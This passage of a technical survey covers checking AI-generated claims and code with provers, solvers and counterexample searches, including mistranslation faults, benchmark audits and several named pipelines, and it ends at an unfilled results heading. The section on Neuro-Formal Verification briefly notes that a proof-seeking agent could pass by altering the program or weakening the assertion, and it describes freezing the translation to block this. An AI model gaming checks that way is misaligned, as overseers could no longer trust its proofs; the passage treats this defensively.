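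In step 2, STADY tests the contracts one at a time and then all together, because several contracts can be too weak in combination. Suppose a function must increase x by at least 4 and calls three others, each of which adds 2 but guarantees only an increase of at least 1. Replacing any one call with its contract still gives at least 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, but replacing all three can give 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Only the combined test finds this problem, and it doesn't show which contract to strengthen.

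Step 3 is often inconclusive because many programs have too many paths to explore. When Petiot and colleagues removed the lemma from the array program, both searches ran out of time and STADY reported "unknown". They then limited the tests to arrays with fewer than five elements, and both searches finished without finding a fault. Under the 2015 version of the method, this result counts as a failure of the prover. Under the 2018 version, it is only a likely failure of the prover, since a longer array might still reveal a fault.

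To test the method, Petiot and colleagues made 2,036 altered copies of 26 correct programs, each copy with a single change to the code or specification. The prover verified 462 of them. For the other 1,574, step 1 found a counterexample in 1,347 cases and step 2 in another 157, so STADY explained 95.5% of the failures. It took 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 12.5 seconds for the failed proof attempts. In the smaller 2015 experiment, it explained 824 of 848 failures.

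These rates show that testing is good at finding faults in programs that have them. They provide much less evidence about correct programs that a prover can't handle, because nearly all the failures came from changes that had introduced a fault. Petiot and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate this case enough. A pipeline that checks mostly correct code could get "unknown" far more often.

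### Timeouts on AI-written invariants

Language models can now supply missing invariants, but a solver still has to check them. In Quokka, a model proposes one invariant for a program, and UAutomizer checks in parallel whether the invariant always holds and whether the program's assertion holds if the invariant is assumed. If both checks succeed, the assertion is proved. If the assertion fails even with the invariant assumed, the assertion is false. Any other combination of results is inconclusive.

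Wei and colleagues sorted the failures into four types. For GPT-5.2, the strongest of the nine models they compared, the counts were:

| What happened | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| UAutomizer refuted the invariant | 56 |
| It proved the invariant but timed out on the assertion | 139 |
| It timed out on the invariant | 230 |
| It timed out on both | 121 |

Timeouts made up 490 of the 546 failures. To find the causes, Wei and colleagues picked 50 timeouts at random from the three best models and read the invariants by hand. Only 7 were wrong. Another 23 repeated the original assertion exactly or almost exactly, so UAutomizer still had the same problem to solve. Nine were trivial facts, such as simple bounds, and five were strong invariants that timed out anyway. In the last six cases, the invariant was correct but the program's own assertion was false. Treating these timeouts as evidence of a wrong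 invariant would have been a mistake in 43 of the 50 cases.

One of the trivial invariants concerned two counters, c and y, which both start at 0 and increase by 1 on each pass through the loop. The model proposed c = y, which a person can verify at a glance, but UAutomizer timed out. Wei and colleagues don't explain why. The loop also adds the fifth power of y to a third variable, and automatic provers often have difficulty with multiplication of variables, so UAutomizer may have spent its time on a part of the program unrelated to the invariant. The time limit was also tight because the aim was to speed up verification. UAutomizer had only 1.2 times as long to check an invariant as it had needed to solve the program without one.

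### Code that passes its tests without a proof

Amrollahi and colleagues compared tests and proofs on 20 tasks from Verina, a set of small programming problems with formal specifications in Lean. Over successive models released in 2025 and 2026, the share of tasks where the models' code passed the tests rose to 100% or close to it, while the share where they produced a valid proof stayed below 10%.

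The two figures measure different skills. The models wrote their own code for the tests, but for the proofs they had to show that a reference program supplied with the task met its specification. The reference programs already had proofs, so the low figure reflects failures to prove true claims, not bugs in the models' code.

In a larger experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each tried to prove their own code correct. They wrote programs for all 189 Verina tasks and for 153 tasks from a second set, VeriBench. If a program compiled and passed its tests, the model that wrote it had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. If these failed, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove that the program violated the specification on some input.

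| Result | Opus 4.6, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed tests, then refuted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed tests, undecided | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |

On Verina, Opus 4.6 proved only 29 of the 142 programs that passed their tests. The tests are the only machine-checked evidence for or against the other 113. Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require proofs because this evidence is missing. But they accept that most of the undecided programs are probably correct, and they found no errors in the ones they inspected, so it would be a serious mistake to treat the unproven share as an error rate.

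The zeros in the second row don't prove that the programs are correct either. A model that usually fails to prove true claims may also fail to find and prove a counterexample. Tests can miss rare bugs, too. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests. The size of the gap also depends on the prover, and stronger models would presumably leave fewer programs undecided.

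## When the formal statement is not the claim

Even if its prover never ran out of time, a pipeline could mislabel a claim, because the prover checks the formal statement and not the AI system's English claim. The result applies to the English claim only if the translation is faithful.

How closely the formal statement must match the claim depends on the verdict. A proof carries over to the claim if the formal statement implies the claim, and a refutation carries over if the claim implies the formal statement, so both carry over only if the two are equivalent. Suppose the claim is that a program sorts any list of positive numbers, and the formal statement covers any list of numbers. Proving the formal statement also proves the claim, but a counterexample containing −3 refutes only the formal statement. If the formal statement covered only lists of up to ten positive numbers, a counterexample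 would refute the claim, but a proof would leave longer lists unchecked.

| Distortion | Example | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A true claim becomes a false statement | "(n − 5) + 5 = n for every natural number n", written in Lean, where subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0 | False rejection, since n = 2 gives 5 |
| A false claim becomes a provable statement | "2n is at least n for every integer n", translated with natural numbers, which leaves out −1 | False acceptance |
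| The premises contradict one another | "n is between 3 and 5", translated as n < 3 and n > 5 | Every claim about n has a proof |
| Part of the claim has no translation | "You are eligible, and the leave is paid", checked against rules with no variable for pay | The solver checks only eligibility |

### Faults in published benchmarks

Such errors occur even in the problem sets that researchers use to compare provers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five sets of mathematical problems written in Lean. Its automatic checks covered about 10,000 problems, counting copies and revised versions separately, and produced 4,833 findings.

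Most of the 4,833 findings are themselves unproven cases. They come from checks that look for risky operations, such as division, and report a finding when they fail to prove the operation harmless, for instance by showing that the divisor is never zero. (Lean sets 2/0 to 0.) The same problem can also appear in several versions, so the number of findings is not the number of broken problems. Only 398 findings come with a machine-checkable certificate of a fault. About half of these seem to come from one benchmark, ProverBench, where the checks flagged 199 uses of axioms, which a prover could cite as proof.

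Some faults make a formal statement unprovable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two small provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, on 20 problems with certified faults of this kind, and neither solved any. After the statements were corrected, the provers solved 3 and 2 of them, respectively. The faults had lowered both scores, but most of the corrected problems were still too hard for these models.

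Other faults make a problem too easy. One formalisation in the benchmark CombiBench had contradictory hypotheses, so a trivial proof was enough. An AI system called Aristotle appeared to solve a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in a public database, but the statement it proved was weaker than the one Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the trivial proof appeared.

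*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites a pipeline that translates a model's answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Since a sound proof checker doesn't accept faulty proofs, mistranslation is the most likely cause of most of these errors.

### Translating back, and translating more than once

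One safeguard is to translate the formal statement back into English. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, turn this into an automatic test, which they tried on two Texas legal codes:

1. A language model formalises the original text.
2. A model translates the formula back into English.
3. A model formalises that English version.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent. If they aren't, the system tries to find the step that went wrong and repair it.

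The test can miss an error in step 1 if the later steps are accurate. Suppose "more than 12 months" becomes "tenureMonths < 12". An accurate back-translation gives "less than 12 months", which an accurate formaliser turns back into "tenureMonths < 12". The formulas match even though both are wrong. To catch the error, somebody has to compare the new English with the original.

Language models can help with such comparisons, but they raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 informal problems alongside their Lean versions, it found 91% of the known faults, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. A pipeline that rejected every flagged translation would lose many good ones.

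Another safeguard is to have several models translate the text and then use a solver to test whether their formulas are equivalent. The solver searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If it proves that none exists, the formulas are equivalent. Comparing the formulas as text would not work, since "if A, then B" and "not A, or B" look different but mean the same. The models need to share a vocabulary, because a solver treats one model's "tenureMonths" and another's "monthsEmployed" as unrelated.

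Requiring several models to agree on the formal translation of a claim doesn't help if they make the same mistake. It also reduces the number of claims that can be checked. If three models each translate correctly 80% of the time and err independently, all three are right only 51% of the time (0.8³).

Disagreement between formalisations can reveal that the original text is ambiguous, as *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found by repeatedly formalising requirements for medical devices. This problem may be common. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which compares several translations of software specifications, also reviewed existing benchmarks and removed 48.43% of the data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies.

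*Beyond Solver Verdicts* compares safeguards against mistranslations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. The paper measures each safeguard by its chance of scoring a randomly chosen faithful translation above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, with ties counting half. Guessing and the solver's verdict both get 0.5. On 950 translations, a vote among five samples reached 0.863. On a separate set of 488, translating back reached only 0.578, which fits the weakness described above.

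A language model trained for the task scored 0.961 on the 950, the best result. During training, a solver compared each candidate formula with a reference formula and labelled it equivalent or not. In use, the model receives only the original problem and the candidate, and gives a probability that they match. That probability is a statistical judgement, so a pipeline that relies on it no longer has an end-to-end guarantee. The training labels also depend on the reference formulas being right.

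### Testing the premises and the negation

A pipeline can test the premises for consistency before it tries to prove anything from them. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin) does this in stages. It first checks the statements taken from the text and stops if they contradict one another. It then adds definitions, dropping any that cause a conflict. Finally, it adds common knowledge supplied by the language model and stops if there is a contradiction.

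A consistency test can catch mistakes in how rules fit together. For example, Amazon's policy checker translated an airline's refund policy into one rule that denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and another that grants refunds to passengers denied boarding. The policy makes denied boarding an exception to the first rule, but the translation omitted the exception. When a chatbot correctly told a passenger denied boarding that a refund was due, the checker found the premises impossible under the translated rules.

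Consistent premises can still be wrong. They may also contain the conclusion, which makes the proof worthless. Pei and colleagues check whether the model has listed the conclusion itself as a definition or as common knowledge, but this check can miss a reworded version. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) also checks that a translated specification is non-trivial, because a requirement that every system meets gives no information about the system under test.

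Trying to prove the negation can also reveal a mistranslated statement. If a textbook theorem is true and a prover refutes its Lean version, the translation must be wrong. The audit's search for counterexamples relies on this. The inference is weaker for a chatbot's claim, because the claim itself may be false. A refutation is then a reason to recheck the translation, starting with whether the counterexample also refutes the original English claim. The test also misses statements that are too weak, since these are usually true.

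### What agreement costs in Amazon's policy checker

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the system behind the leave-policy example. A language model turns a company's policy document into rules, which experts can inspect, test and correct. Three models then translate each exchange with the chatbot, and by default all three translations must support "if the premises, then the claim". A translation that makes the premises contradictory doesn't count.

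The researchers report "soundness" above 99%, but they define this as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the figures needed to judge the trade-off. They tested 377 correct answers and 186 incorrect or unsupported ones three times each, using policy rules that no person had corrected.

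| Method | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One translation | 4.8% (27 of 558) | 28.0% (317 of 1,131) |
| Two of three translations agree | 2.5% (14) | 16.9% (191) |
| All three agree | 1.8% (10) | 14.9% (169) |
| Three language-model judges agree, no solver | 5.4% (30) | 32.4% (366) |

Requiring all three translations to agree prevented 17 wrong approvals but also lost 148 correct ones, about nine for each error it avoided. With a single translation, the system did about as well as the panel of judges, so its lower error rate depended on cross-checking the translations.

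Most of the loss came earlier, though. Even with one translation, the system failed to approve 72% of the correct answers, probably in part because policies were poorly translated. In a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised approvals of correct answers from 11 of 44 to 20 of 44 and cut wrong approvals from two to none. The researchers ran some of the tests while making the corrections, so this may overstate the gain. Some of the work involved deciding what the policy meant. For example, it offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it.

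An and colleagues argue that these losses are acceptable in regulated industries because the chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to a person. That argument depends on treating the answer as unapproved rather than false.

Their own example shows how easily the two are confused. A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting a park in the low season, and a chatbot replies that this isn't enough. Paying in cash would cost $35.75, but buying some discounted credit first lowers the total to about $35.34. In ordinary English, the chatbot is wrong, because the senior can afford to get in. But the formal claim is only that the visitor doesn't get in, and the premises don't settle whether the visitor buys credit. The verdict is therefore "satisfiable", which suggests missing information, although the scenario with credit refutes the chatbot's answer.

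### Sending only some claims to the solver

Some claims don't translate well into logic. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that splits an answer into small claims and sorts them by type. The system sends claims about logic, mathematics and the order of events to an SMT solver, and vague, probabilistic and common-sense claims to a panel of language models.

In VERGE, a model writes three formulas for each claim sent to the solver, and at least two must be equivalent. VERGE also translates the formula back into English as a check. If the formulas disagree, it can prompt for a new formula that implies the old one. This can fix a formula that is too weak, but not one that is too strong.

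If the solver times out, the claim goes to the panel, so it isn't rejected just because the search failed. But the panel's support earns 0.9 points, nearly as much as the 1.0 for a proof. An open claim, which the premises neither prove nor disprove, earns 0.7. By the paper's formula, an answer with three proved claims and one open claim scores nearly 0.8, above the 0.75 needed to pass. Singh and colleagues warn that people may trust a "verified" label too much, and that a mistranslation can produce "verified hallucinations".

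The paper's opening illustration mislabels a claim. Its premises are that all cats are mammals and that Felix is a cat, and it marks "Felix barks" as unsatisfiable because no premise supports it. By the paper's definitions, the claim is possible, since the premises don't rule out a barking cat.

The experiments suggest that sorting the claims helps. With GPT-OSS-120B, VERGE answered 30.5% of questions correctly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many subjects, but 15.2% when every claim had to go to the solver. On logic puzzles, removing the solver lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 70.2%. These figures measure the accuracy of final answers after up to three rounds of revision, not how often VERGE approves a wrong answer or rejects a correct one, so they can't be compared with Amazon's.

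### Telling translation errors from reasoning errors

When a prover can't confirm a step in a model's reasoning, the step may be illogical or the translation may be wrong. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, separate some of these cases by using problems whose answers are already known. Their system, MATP, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o translates the premises, the reasoning steps and the conclusion together, which helps to keep the vocabulary consistent.
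2. A theorem prover tries to prove the conclusion and its negation from the premises alone. If the result differs from the known answer, the model's reasoning can't be to blame, because the prover hasn't used it. Either the translation or the known answer is wrong.
3. MATP then translates everything again. After three failed attempts, it records an error and sets the case aside.
4. If the result matches, the prover tests each reasoning step and its negation, and MATP labels the step true, false or unknown.

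Across 10,830 reasoning chains from ten models, MATP set aside about 1% of cases on each of two data sets with simple, regular sentences, and 31.92% on FOLIO, which people wrote in more natural English. Without step 2, MATP might have counted many of these failures as errors in the models' reasoning.

Most failures came from translation. GPT-4o sometimes wrote "either a plant or an animal" as a formula that allows both, although the instructions covered this mistake. It also sometimes used two different predicates for the same phrase, which broke the link between premises. Showing GPT-4o its failed translation didn't improve its results. At least seven FOLIO problems also seemed to have faulty labels.

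This method needs a known answer, which a pipeline checking new output doesn't have. It also detects only translation errors that change the verdict on the conclusion. In one chain, a model reasoned correctly that Leo, a pet dog, is an animal. One of its steps was "A pet dog is a type of pet", which GPT-4o translated as "every dog is a pet". The premises don't imply that, so MATP labelled the step "unknown" and counted it as a flaw in the reasoning. The right translation, "everything that is both a pet and a dog is a pet", is true whatever the premises are.

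## How counterexamples are found and checked

There are five main methods of looking for a counterexample. They search in different ways, so finding nothing means something different in each.

| Method | What goes in | What it searches | What comes out | What an empty result means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | A property that a program can test on given values | A random sample of values | Values that break the property | The property held for the sample |
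| Finite model finding | Premises and a claim in logic | Every scenario up to a fixed size | A small scenario | No counterexample of that size exists |
| Bounded model checking | A program and an assertion | Every run in which loops repeat at most k times | A step-by-step run | No violation occurs within the bound |
| SMT solving | The premises and the negated claim | Possible values of the unknowns, narrowed down by deduction | A model, which gives each unknown a value | "Unsatisfiable" proves the claim, and "unknown" leaves it open |
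| Guessing by a language model | The claim, usually in a formal language | Whatever cases the model thinks of | A case and a proof that it works | The model found no case, or could not prove that one works |

### Samples, small scenarios and short runs

In *QuickCheck*, Claessen and Hughes present a random testing tool for Haskell programs. The programmer writes a property, such as "reversing a list twice gives back the same list", and the tool tests it on random inputs. Programmers can also write their own input generators, which helps when ordinary random values would rarely reach the cases that matter.

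Lean has a similar tool called Plausible. By default it runs 100 tests, starting with small values and working up, according to its documentation, *Plausible.Tactic*. The claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime first fails at n = 40. A hundred numbers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 100 would miss every failure only about once in three million runs. If test number k instead draws from 0 to k, the early tests can't reach 40, and the chance of missing every failure rises to about 1 in 400. Neither version would find the three 17-digit numbers whose cubes add up to 42.

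If Plausible finds a counterexample, it also constructs a proof that the property fails for that example, so the refutation is reliable. If all 100 tests pass, it acts like "admit", a Lean command that accepts a goal without proof. A pipeline that checks only for error messages could therefore count 100 passed tests as a proof.

The tool Plausible doesn't count values that violate the claim's premises. lean-ja's *plausible*, a page from a Japanese guide to Lean, gives the example "if a ≠ a, then a ≤ 1". No number satisfies the premise, so Plausible gives up after 100 attempts. The claim is still true, because a counterexample would have to satisfy the premise.

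Finite model finders search every scenario up to a given size. *Nitpick*, by Blanchette and Nipkow, describes one called Nitpick, a counterexample generator for the proof assistant Isabelle. Nitpick uses the same search engine as Alloy, a language for modelling software designs. Small scenarios are often enough to find a counterexample. In *Theory Manual_Nits*, a file of examples for Nitpick's manual, a search with only four numbers refutes "if n is odd, then n − 2 is odd". The claim fails for n = 1 because subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0 in Isabelle, as in Lean, so 1 − 2 is 0, which is even.

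This method works poorly for the prime-number claim. A scenario that contains only the numbers 0 to 9 cannot include even 41, the value at n = 0. To check n = 40, the scenario must include 1,681.

A bounded model checker can check many values of n at once. Suppose a program takes n as input, computes n² + n + 41 and looks for a divisor by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on. The checker translates all runs with at most k trial divisions into one formula, with n as an unknown, and a solver searches for a run that finds a divisor. With k = 39, the program tries divisors up to 40, and the checker finds no counterexample for any n the computer's integers can handle. With k = 40, the program also tries 41, and the checker can return n = 40.

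The smaller bound fails because no value of the formula has a divisor between 2 and 40. Whether a number d divides the value at n depends only on the remainder when n is divided by d. If d is between 2 and 40, this remainder is below 40, so if d divides any value, it also divides the value at some n below 40. But those values are all primes of at least 41, so d cannot divide them.

### From a solver's model to a failing test

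To test the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0, an SMT solver searches for such an n and two whole numbers a and b, both greater than 1, such that a × b = n² + n + 41. If the solver returns n = 40, a = 41 and b = 41, anyone can check the result with arithmetic. The solver may also return "unknown".

Models of programs are harder to read. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (Huang, Meyer and Oriol, 2026) describes Proof2Test, a tool that turns them into tests for Eiffel programs. The paper's main example is a function that should return the largest element of an array. It stores the first element, then goes through the rest from position 2, replacing the stored value whenever it finds a larger one. But it stops at the last position, before checking the element there.

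The prover reports only that one requirement, that no element be larger than the result, "may be violated". But internally the solver has a counterexample, an array of 11,800 elements with 0 in the second-to-last position and 5 in the last.

Proof2Test reduces the counterexample to two elements, 0 and 1. The function starts at position 2, which is the last, so it stops immediately and returns 0. Proof2Test writes this case as an ordinary test, which fails when the programmer runs it.

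Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2022), in *Improving Counterexample Quality from Failed Program Verification*, describe a tool that simplifies counterexamples. It adds a condition that the array must be shorter than some limit, then runs the prover again. If the proof still fails in the same way, the solver has found a shorter counterexample. The tool searches for the smallest length that still gives a counterexample, then reduces each element in the same way. In their experiments, 108 of 125 reduced numbers were between −2 and 2, usually after fewer than four extra prover runs per number.

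The 2026 article says that an evaluation on 20 Eiffel programs produced useful failing tests in most cases, in under half a second on average. The original study, *A failed proof can yield a useful test* (Huang and Meyer, 2022), lists nine programs in 49 faulty versions, each with one deliberate error in the code or its contract. Proof2Test generated a test for each version, and when run, 37 of the tests failed and 12 passed.

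### Spurious counterexamples and replay

The 12 passing tests came from spurious counterexamples, where the verifier reports a failure that doesn't happen in the real program. Huang and Meyer traced all 12 to incomplete specifications, such as contracts that are too weak.

*Explaining Counterexamples with Giant-Step Assertion Checking* (Becker, Lourenço and Marché, 2021) gives an example in which the solver picks a value that the contract allows but the code never produces. A function sets x to n + 1, but its contract guarantees only that x will be greater than n. The main program calls the function with n = 2 and then asserts that x is 3. The solver returns x = 4, which satisfies the contract and violates the assertion, although x is 3 when the program runs.

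The remedy is to replay the counterexample on the real program. Becker and colleagues add a second run that helps to explain a replay that passes:

1. Their tool runs the program on the counterexample's inputs. If the assertion that the prover couldn't prove fails, the program violates its specification.
2. If the run passes, the tool runs the program again. This time it skips the inside of each function call and loop and takes the resulting values from the counterexample. If those values break the contract or loop invariant, it discards the counterexample as invalid. If they satisfy it but a later check fails, the contract or invariant is too weak.

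STADY, the testing tool described earlier, also separates wrong code from weak contracts, but it has to generate new tests, whereas Becker and colleagues reuse the values the solver already found. Their method reached the same diagnoses on all 16 of the altered programs they could carry over from the STADY experiments. It did less well on 247 checks of programs in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for verification. It identified 57 violations and 14 wrong counterexamples, couldn't separate violations from weak contracts in 22 cases, and left the other 154 uncategorised. One difficulty is that a running program often can't check an assertion about all values.

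An imprecise model of a program's surroundings can also produce spurious counterexamples. If the prover has no information that a function leaves a variable unchanged, the solver can give that variable any value after the call, which is known as the frame problem. *How the Analyzer can Help the User Help the Analyzer* (2021) reports that engineers using SPARK tend to think about how the whole program runs and struggle with the prover's way of reasoning. Counterexamples that reflect only the prover's limits can therefore confuse them.

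Solvers also approximate. An SMT solver that returns "unknown" may still produce a model, but the model is not guaranteed to satisfy the formula. Nitpick approximates infinite sets by finite ones, which may explain a case reported by van Rijnswou, an Isabelle user. Nitpick gave counterexamples to the statement that a × (1/b) = a/b for every nonzero b, although the statement is true and Isabelle had found a proof of it. One counterexample was a = 2 and b = 2, where both sides equal 1. Nitpick can label a result "potentially spurious" and run one of Isabelle's automatic provers to check it.

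A counterexample can be replayed only if it contains enough readable information. *ExVerus* (2026) describes a case where Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, produced a query of 7,083 lines. The developers of Verus decided to drop support for counterexamples because they contained misleading values. ExVerus constructs a separate, shorter query that keeps the program's own variable names, so the resulting counterexample is easier to read and replay.

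The counterexample must also specify every choice that could affect the run, such as the starting value of an uninitialised variable. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a standard format for verification tasks, requires this so that an interpreter can follow the run step by step. If the run violates the specification, the pipeline has refuted the claim. If it doesn't, the pipeline should discard the counterexample but leave the claim undecided, because another input might fail.

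### Guessing a case and proving that it works

A language model may find a counterexample without a systematic search. For the prime-number claim, it could propose n = 41, since 41² + 41 + 41 is a multiple of 41. It would then write a Lean proof that the value, 41 × 43 = 1,763, is not prime. If Lean accepts the proof, it doesn't matter how the model found the number.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, trained language models to find counterexamples. The only set of counterexample problems they knew of had 1,216 entries, all in ordinary language, so they made new problems from proved theorems. Suppose a theorem says that for every x, if H₁ and H₂ hold, then C holds. Dropping H₁ leaves "for every x, if H₂ holds, then C holds", which may be false. A counterexample is an x for which H₂ holds and C does not.

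One of their theorems concerns a sequence of whole numbers whose rule and three given terms imply that x(14) = x(13) + 103. According to the theorem, if x(13) is not 420, then x(14) is not 523. Without the condition on x(13), the statement is false, and a sequence with x(13) = 420 is a counterexample because its x(14) is 523.

Dropping a hypothesis doesn't always make a statement false. Li and colleagues first remove hypotheses that the known proof doesn't use, but a proof may use a hypothesis that the theorem doesn't need. For example, one can prove "if n is even, then n² + n is even" by noting that n² is then even too. This proof uses the hypothesis, but n² + n is even for every n, so the statement remains true without it. The new problems are therefore only candidates until Lean accepts a proof that a counterexample exists.

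The method turned 321,929 theorems into 575,039 candidate problems. Li and colleagues then trained two small models, one to propose a case and the other to write the proof. The models repeatedly attempted problems and learned from their successes, but they often had none on hard problems.

Li and colleagues added a second reward. Any counterexample to the shortened statement must violate H₁, because otherwise the original theorem would make C true. The prover therefore also tries to prove that some x violates H₁, which is often easier. A proof that a counterexample exists earns 0.8 points, and a proof that some x violates H₁ earns 0.2. On problems held back from training, first-try success was about 49% with both rewards and 43% with only the main reward.

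Lean checks that a counterexample exists, not that the prover used the proposed one. A wrong guess can therefore earn a reward if the prover finds a different counterexample. This makes training less accurate, but the refutation is still valid because any counterexample disproves the claim.

Li and colleagues tested the trained models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What a counterexample shows | Problems | Solved on first try, best other model | Solved on first try, trained models | Solved within nine tries, trained models |
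| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For-Counter | A mathematical claim based on a textbook problem is false | 1,058 | 127 | 222 | 302 |
| Veri-Reason | A step in an attempted proof is false | About 3,000 | 144 | 213 | 295 |
| Veri-Formalize | The formal version of a correct theorem is false, so the translation is wrong | About 3,000 | 111 | 174 | 313 |

First-try success rose by 74%, 47% and 56% in relative terms. The last two benchmarks are close to what a verification pipeline needs, because refuting a statement in them can identify a bad reasoning step or a bad translation that would otherwise remain unproven.

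Even so, the trained models failed on the first try on 79% of the problems in For-Counter and over 90% of those in the other two benchmarks. Some of these problems may have no counterexample, since the benchmarks contain errors, but these models' failure to find a counterexample is still weak evidence that a claim is true. Stronger models would presumably find more.

Proving that a counterexample worked seems to have been a larger obstacle than proposing one. On the held-out problems, training only the model that proposed counterexamples raised first-try success from 26% to 31%, while training only the prover raised it to 47%. The small models also made simple arithmetic mistakes and sometimes did not use the proposed counterexample, so the relative difficulty may differ for larger models.

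### Bug reports about incomplete programs

Replay requires a complete program, but a language model reviewing code is often given only one function. Whether that function has a bug may depend on code the model wasn't given. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, by Liu, Li and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and other institutions, proposes a way to judge bug reports based on partial code.

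A completion is the visible code plus whatever is needed to make a full program. A bug report is correct if at least one admissible completion has the bug. A report that the code is safe is correct only if every admissible completion is safe. If some completions have the bug and others don't, the visible code doesn't determine whether the full program has it.

When code is missing, the result depends on which ways of filling it in are allowed. One report to the developers of cURL, a widely used data-transfer program, alleged that a function could copy a string into a buffer too small to hold it. The function checks the string's reported length first, so the overflow can happen only if a missing routine returns a badly formed string or reports the wrong length. The report is correct if that routine can be any code that compiles, but wrong if it has to work as its name and use suggest. The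 real routine works that way, and cURL's developers rejected the report.

Liu and colleagues built WitGen, a tool that tests bug reports. A coding agent using GPT-5.4 writes a completion it considers plausible and an input that should trigger the bug. The program then runs, and a separate check, such as a memory-error detector, determines whether the bug occurred. The agent has up to three attempts.

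| Reports tested | Total | Bug demonstrated realistically | Bug demonstrated unrealistically | No demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known security vulnerabilities | 50 | 43 | 0 | 7 |
| Real assertion failures in coding problems | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| False "AI slop" reports about cURL | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| False reports of assertion failures in coding problems | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The zeros for false reports overstate how well the check works, because the researchers already knew these reports were false and so counted any demonstration as unrealistic. Without that knowledge, a pipeline would have had a working demonstration for 11 of the 27 false reports.

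Some of these demonstrations relied on things that never happen in cURL. One function stores a character without checking for space, and the agent wrote a program that called it twice with a one-byte buffer. In cURL, the calling code checks for space first. Another demonstration had two threads using the same data at once, although cURL never runs that function concurrently. The agent found demonstrations for 19 of the 27 false reports when the researchers allowed any completion that compiled, but for none when they added the missing facts to the prompts.

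The seven real vulnerabilities without a demonstration show that code can be vulnerable even when the pipeline finds no demonstration. A demonstration in an invented program doesn't prove that the real program has the bug, but the pipeline can try to reproduce the failure in the full code if it is available. If it isn't, the demonstration still identifies an assumption to check, such as whether callers always leave enough space.

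## Searching for a proof and a refutation together

A failed search for a counterexample leaves a claim open, and so does a failed search for a proof. Many pipelines therefore run both on the same claim. They give the prover the formal statement and its negation, either in parallel or one after the other, and act on the results:

| Proof of the statement | Proof of its negation | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
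| Found | Not found | Accept |
| Not found | Found | Reject |
| Not found | Not found | Abstain |
| Found | Found | Abstain and look for a fault |

The last row can't occur if the prover is sound, the premises are consistent and both searches use the same premises and statement. If it does, neither result should count until somebody finds the fault. The premises may contradict one another, or the two searches may have used different translations.

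The third row covers true claims that are hard to prove, false claims that are hard to refute, and claims that the premises or axioms leave open.

### Freezing the translation before the search

In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research applies this scheme to Python programs. The input is a function, its docstring (a short description in the code) and an assertion about its result. An AI agent translates them into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. An agent that only wants a proof could get one by changing the program or weakening the assertion, so the pipeline fixes most of the translation before the agent sees what it has to prove:

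1. The agent reads the documentation of the library functions that the program calls, and defines them in Dafny.
2. It reads the docstring and writes a precondition, which states what inputs the function accepts. It has not yet seen the assertion.
3. It translates the program, labelling each line either with the Python line it comes from or as an addition. The only feedback is about syntax and types, which gives the agent no help in repairing a bug.
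4. It translates the assertion.
5. It searches for a proof, adding lemmas and loop invariants as needed. After every round, a script checks that the library definitions, precondition, program and assertion are unchanged.

The paper's example is a function that adds 1 to every number in a non-empty list and returns the average. The assertion is that the result is 1 more than the original list's average. If the list has n numbers with sum S, the function returns (S + n)/n, which is S/n + 1. To prove this, Dafny needs two lemmas from the agent. One is that adding 1 to each of n numbers adds n to their sum, and the other is a fact about division that Dafny doesn't find by itself.

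A buggy version adds 1 only once, to the sum, and returns (S + 1)/n. To refute it, the pipeline keeps everything from steps 1 to 3 and negates the assertion. Alone, the negated assertion would mean that the function is wrong for every list, which is false because S + 1 is the right answer for a list of one number. The agent therefore proposes an input, [0, 0], and the pipeline adds it as a precondition. The function returns 1/2 for this list, the assertion requires 1, and Dafny proves that the two values differ.

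The pipeline then replaces the negated assertion with "false" and runs Dafny again. If Dafny can prove that too, the premises are contradictory and the refutation is worthless. The pipeline can't refute a program that fails on the proposed input only in some runs, for instance depending on the time of day, because Dafny must prove that every run on that input fails.

### Results on 206 programs

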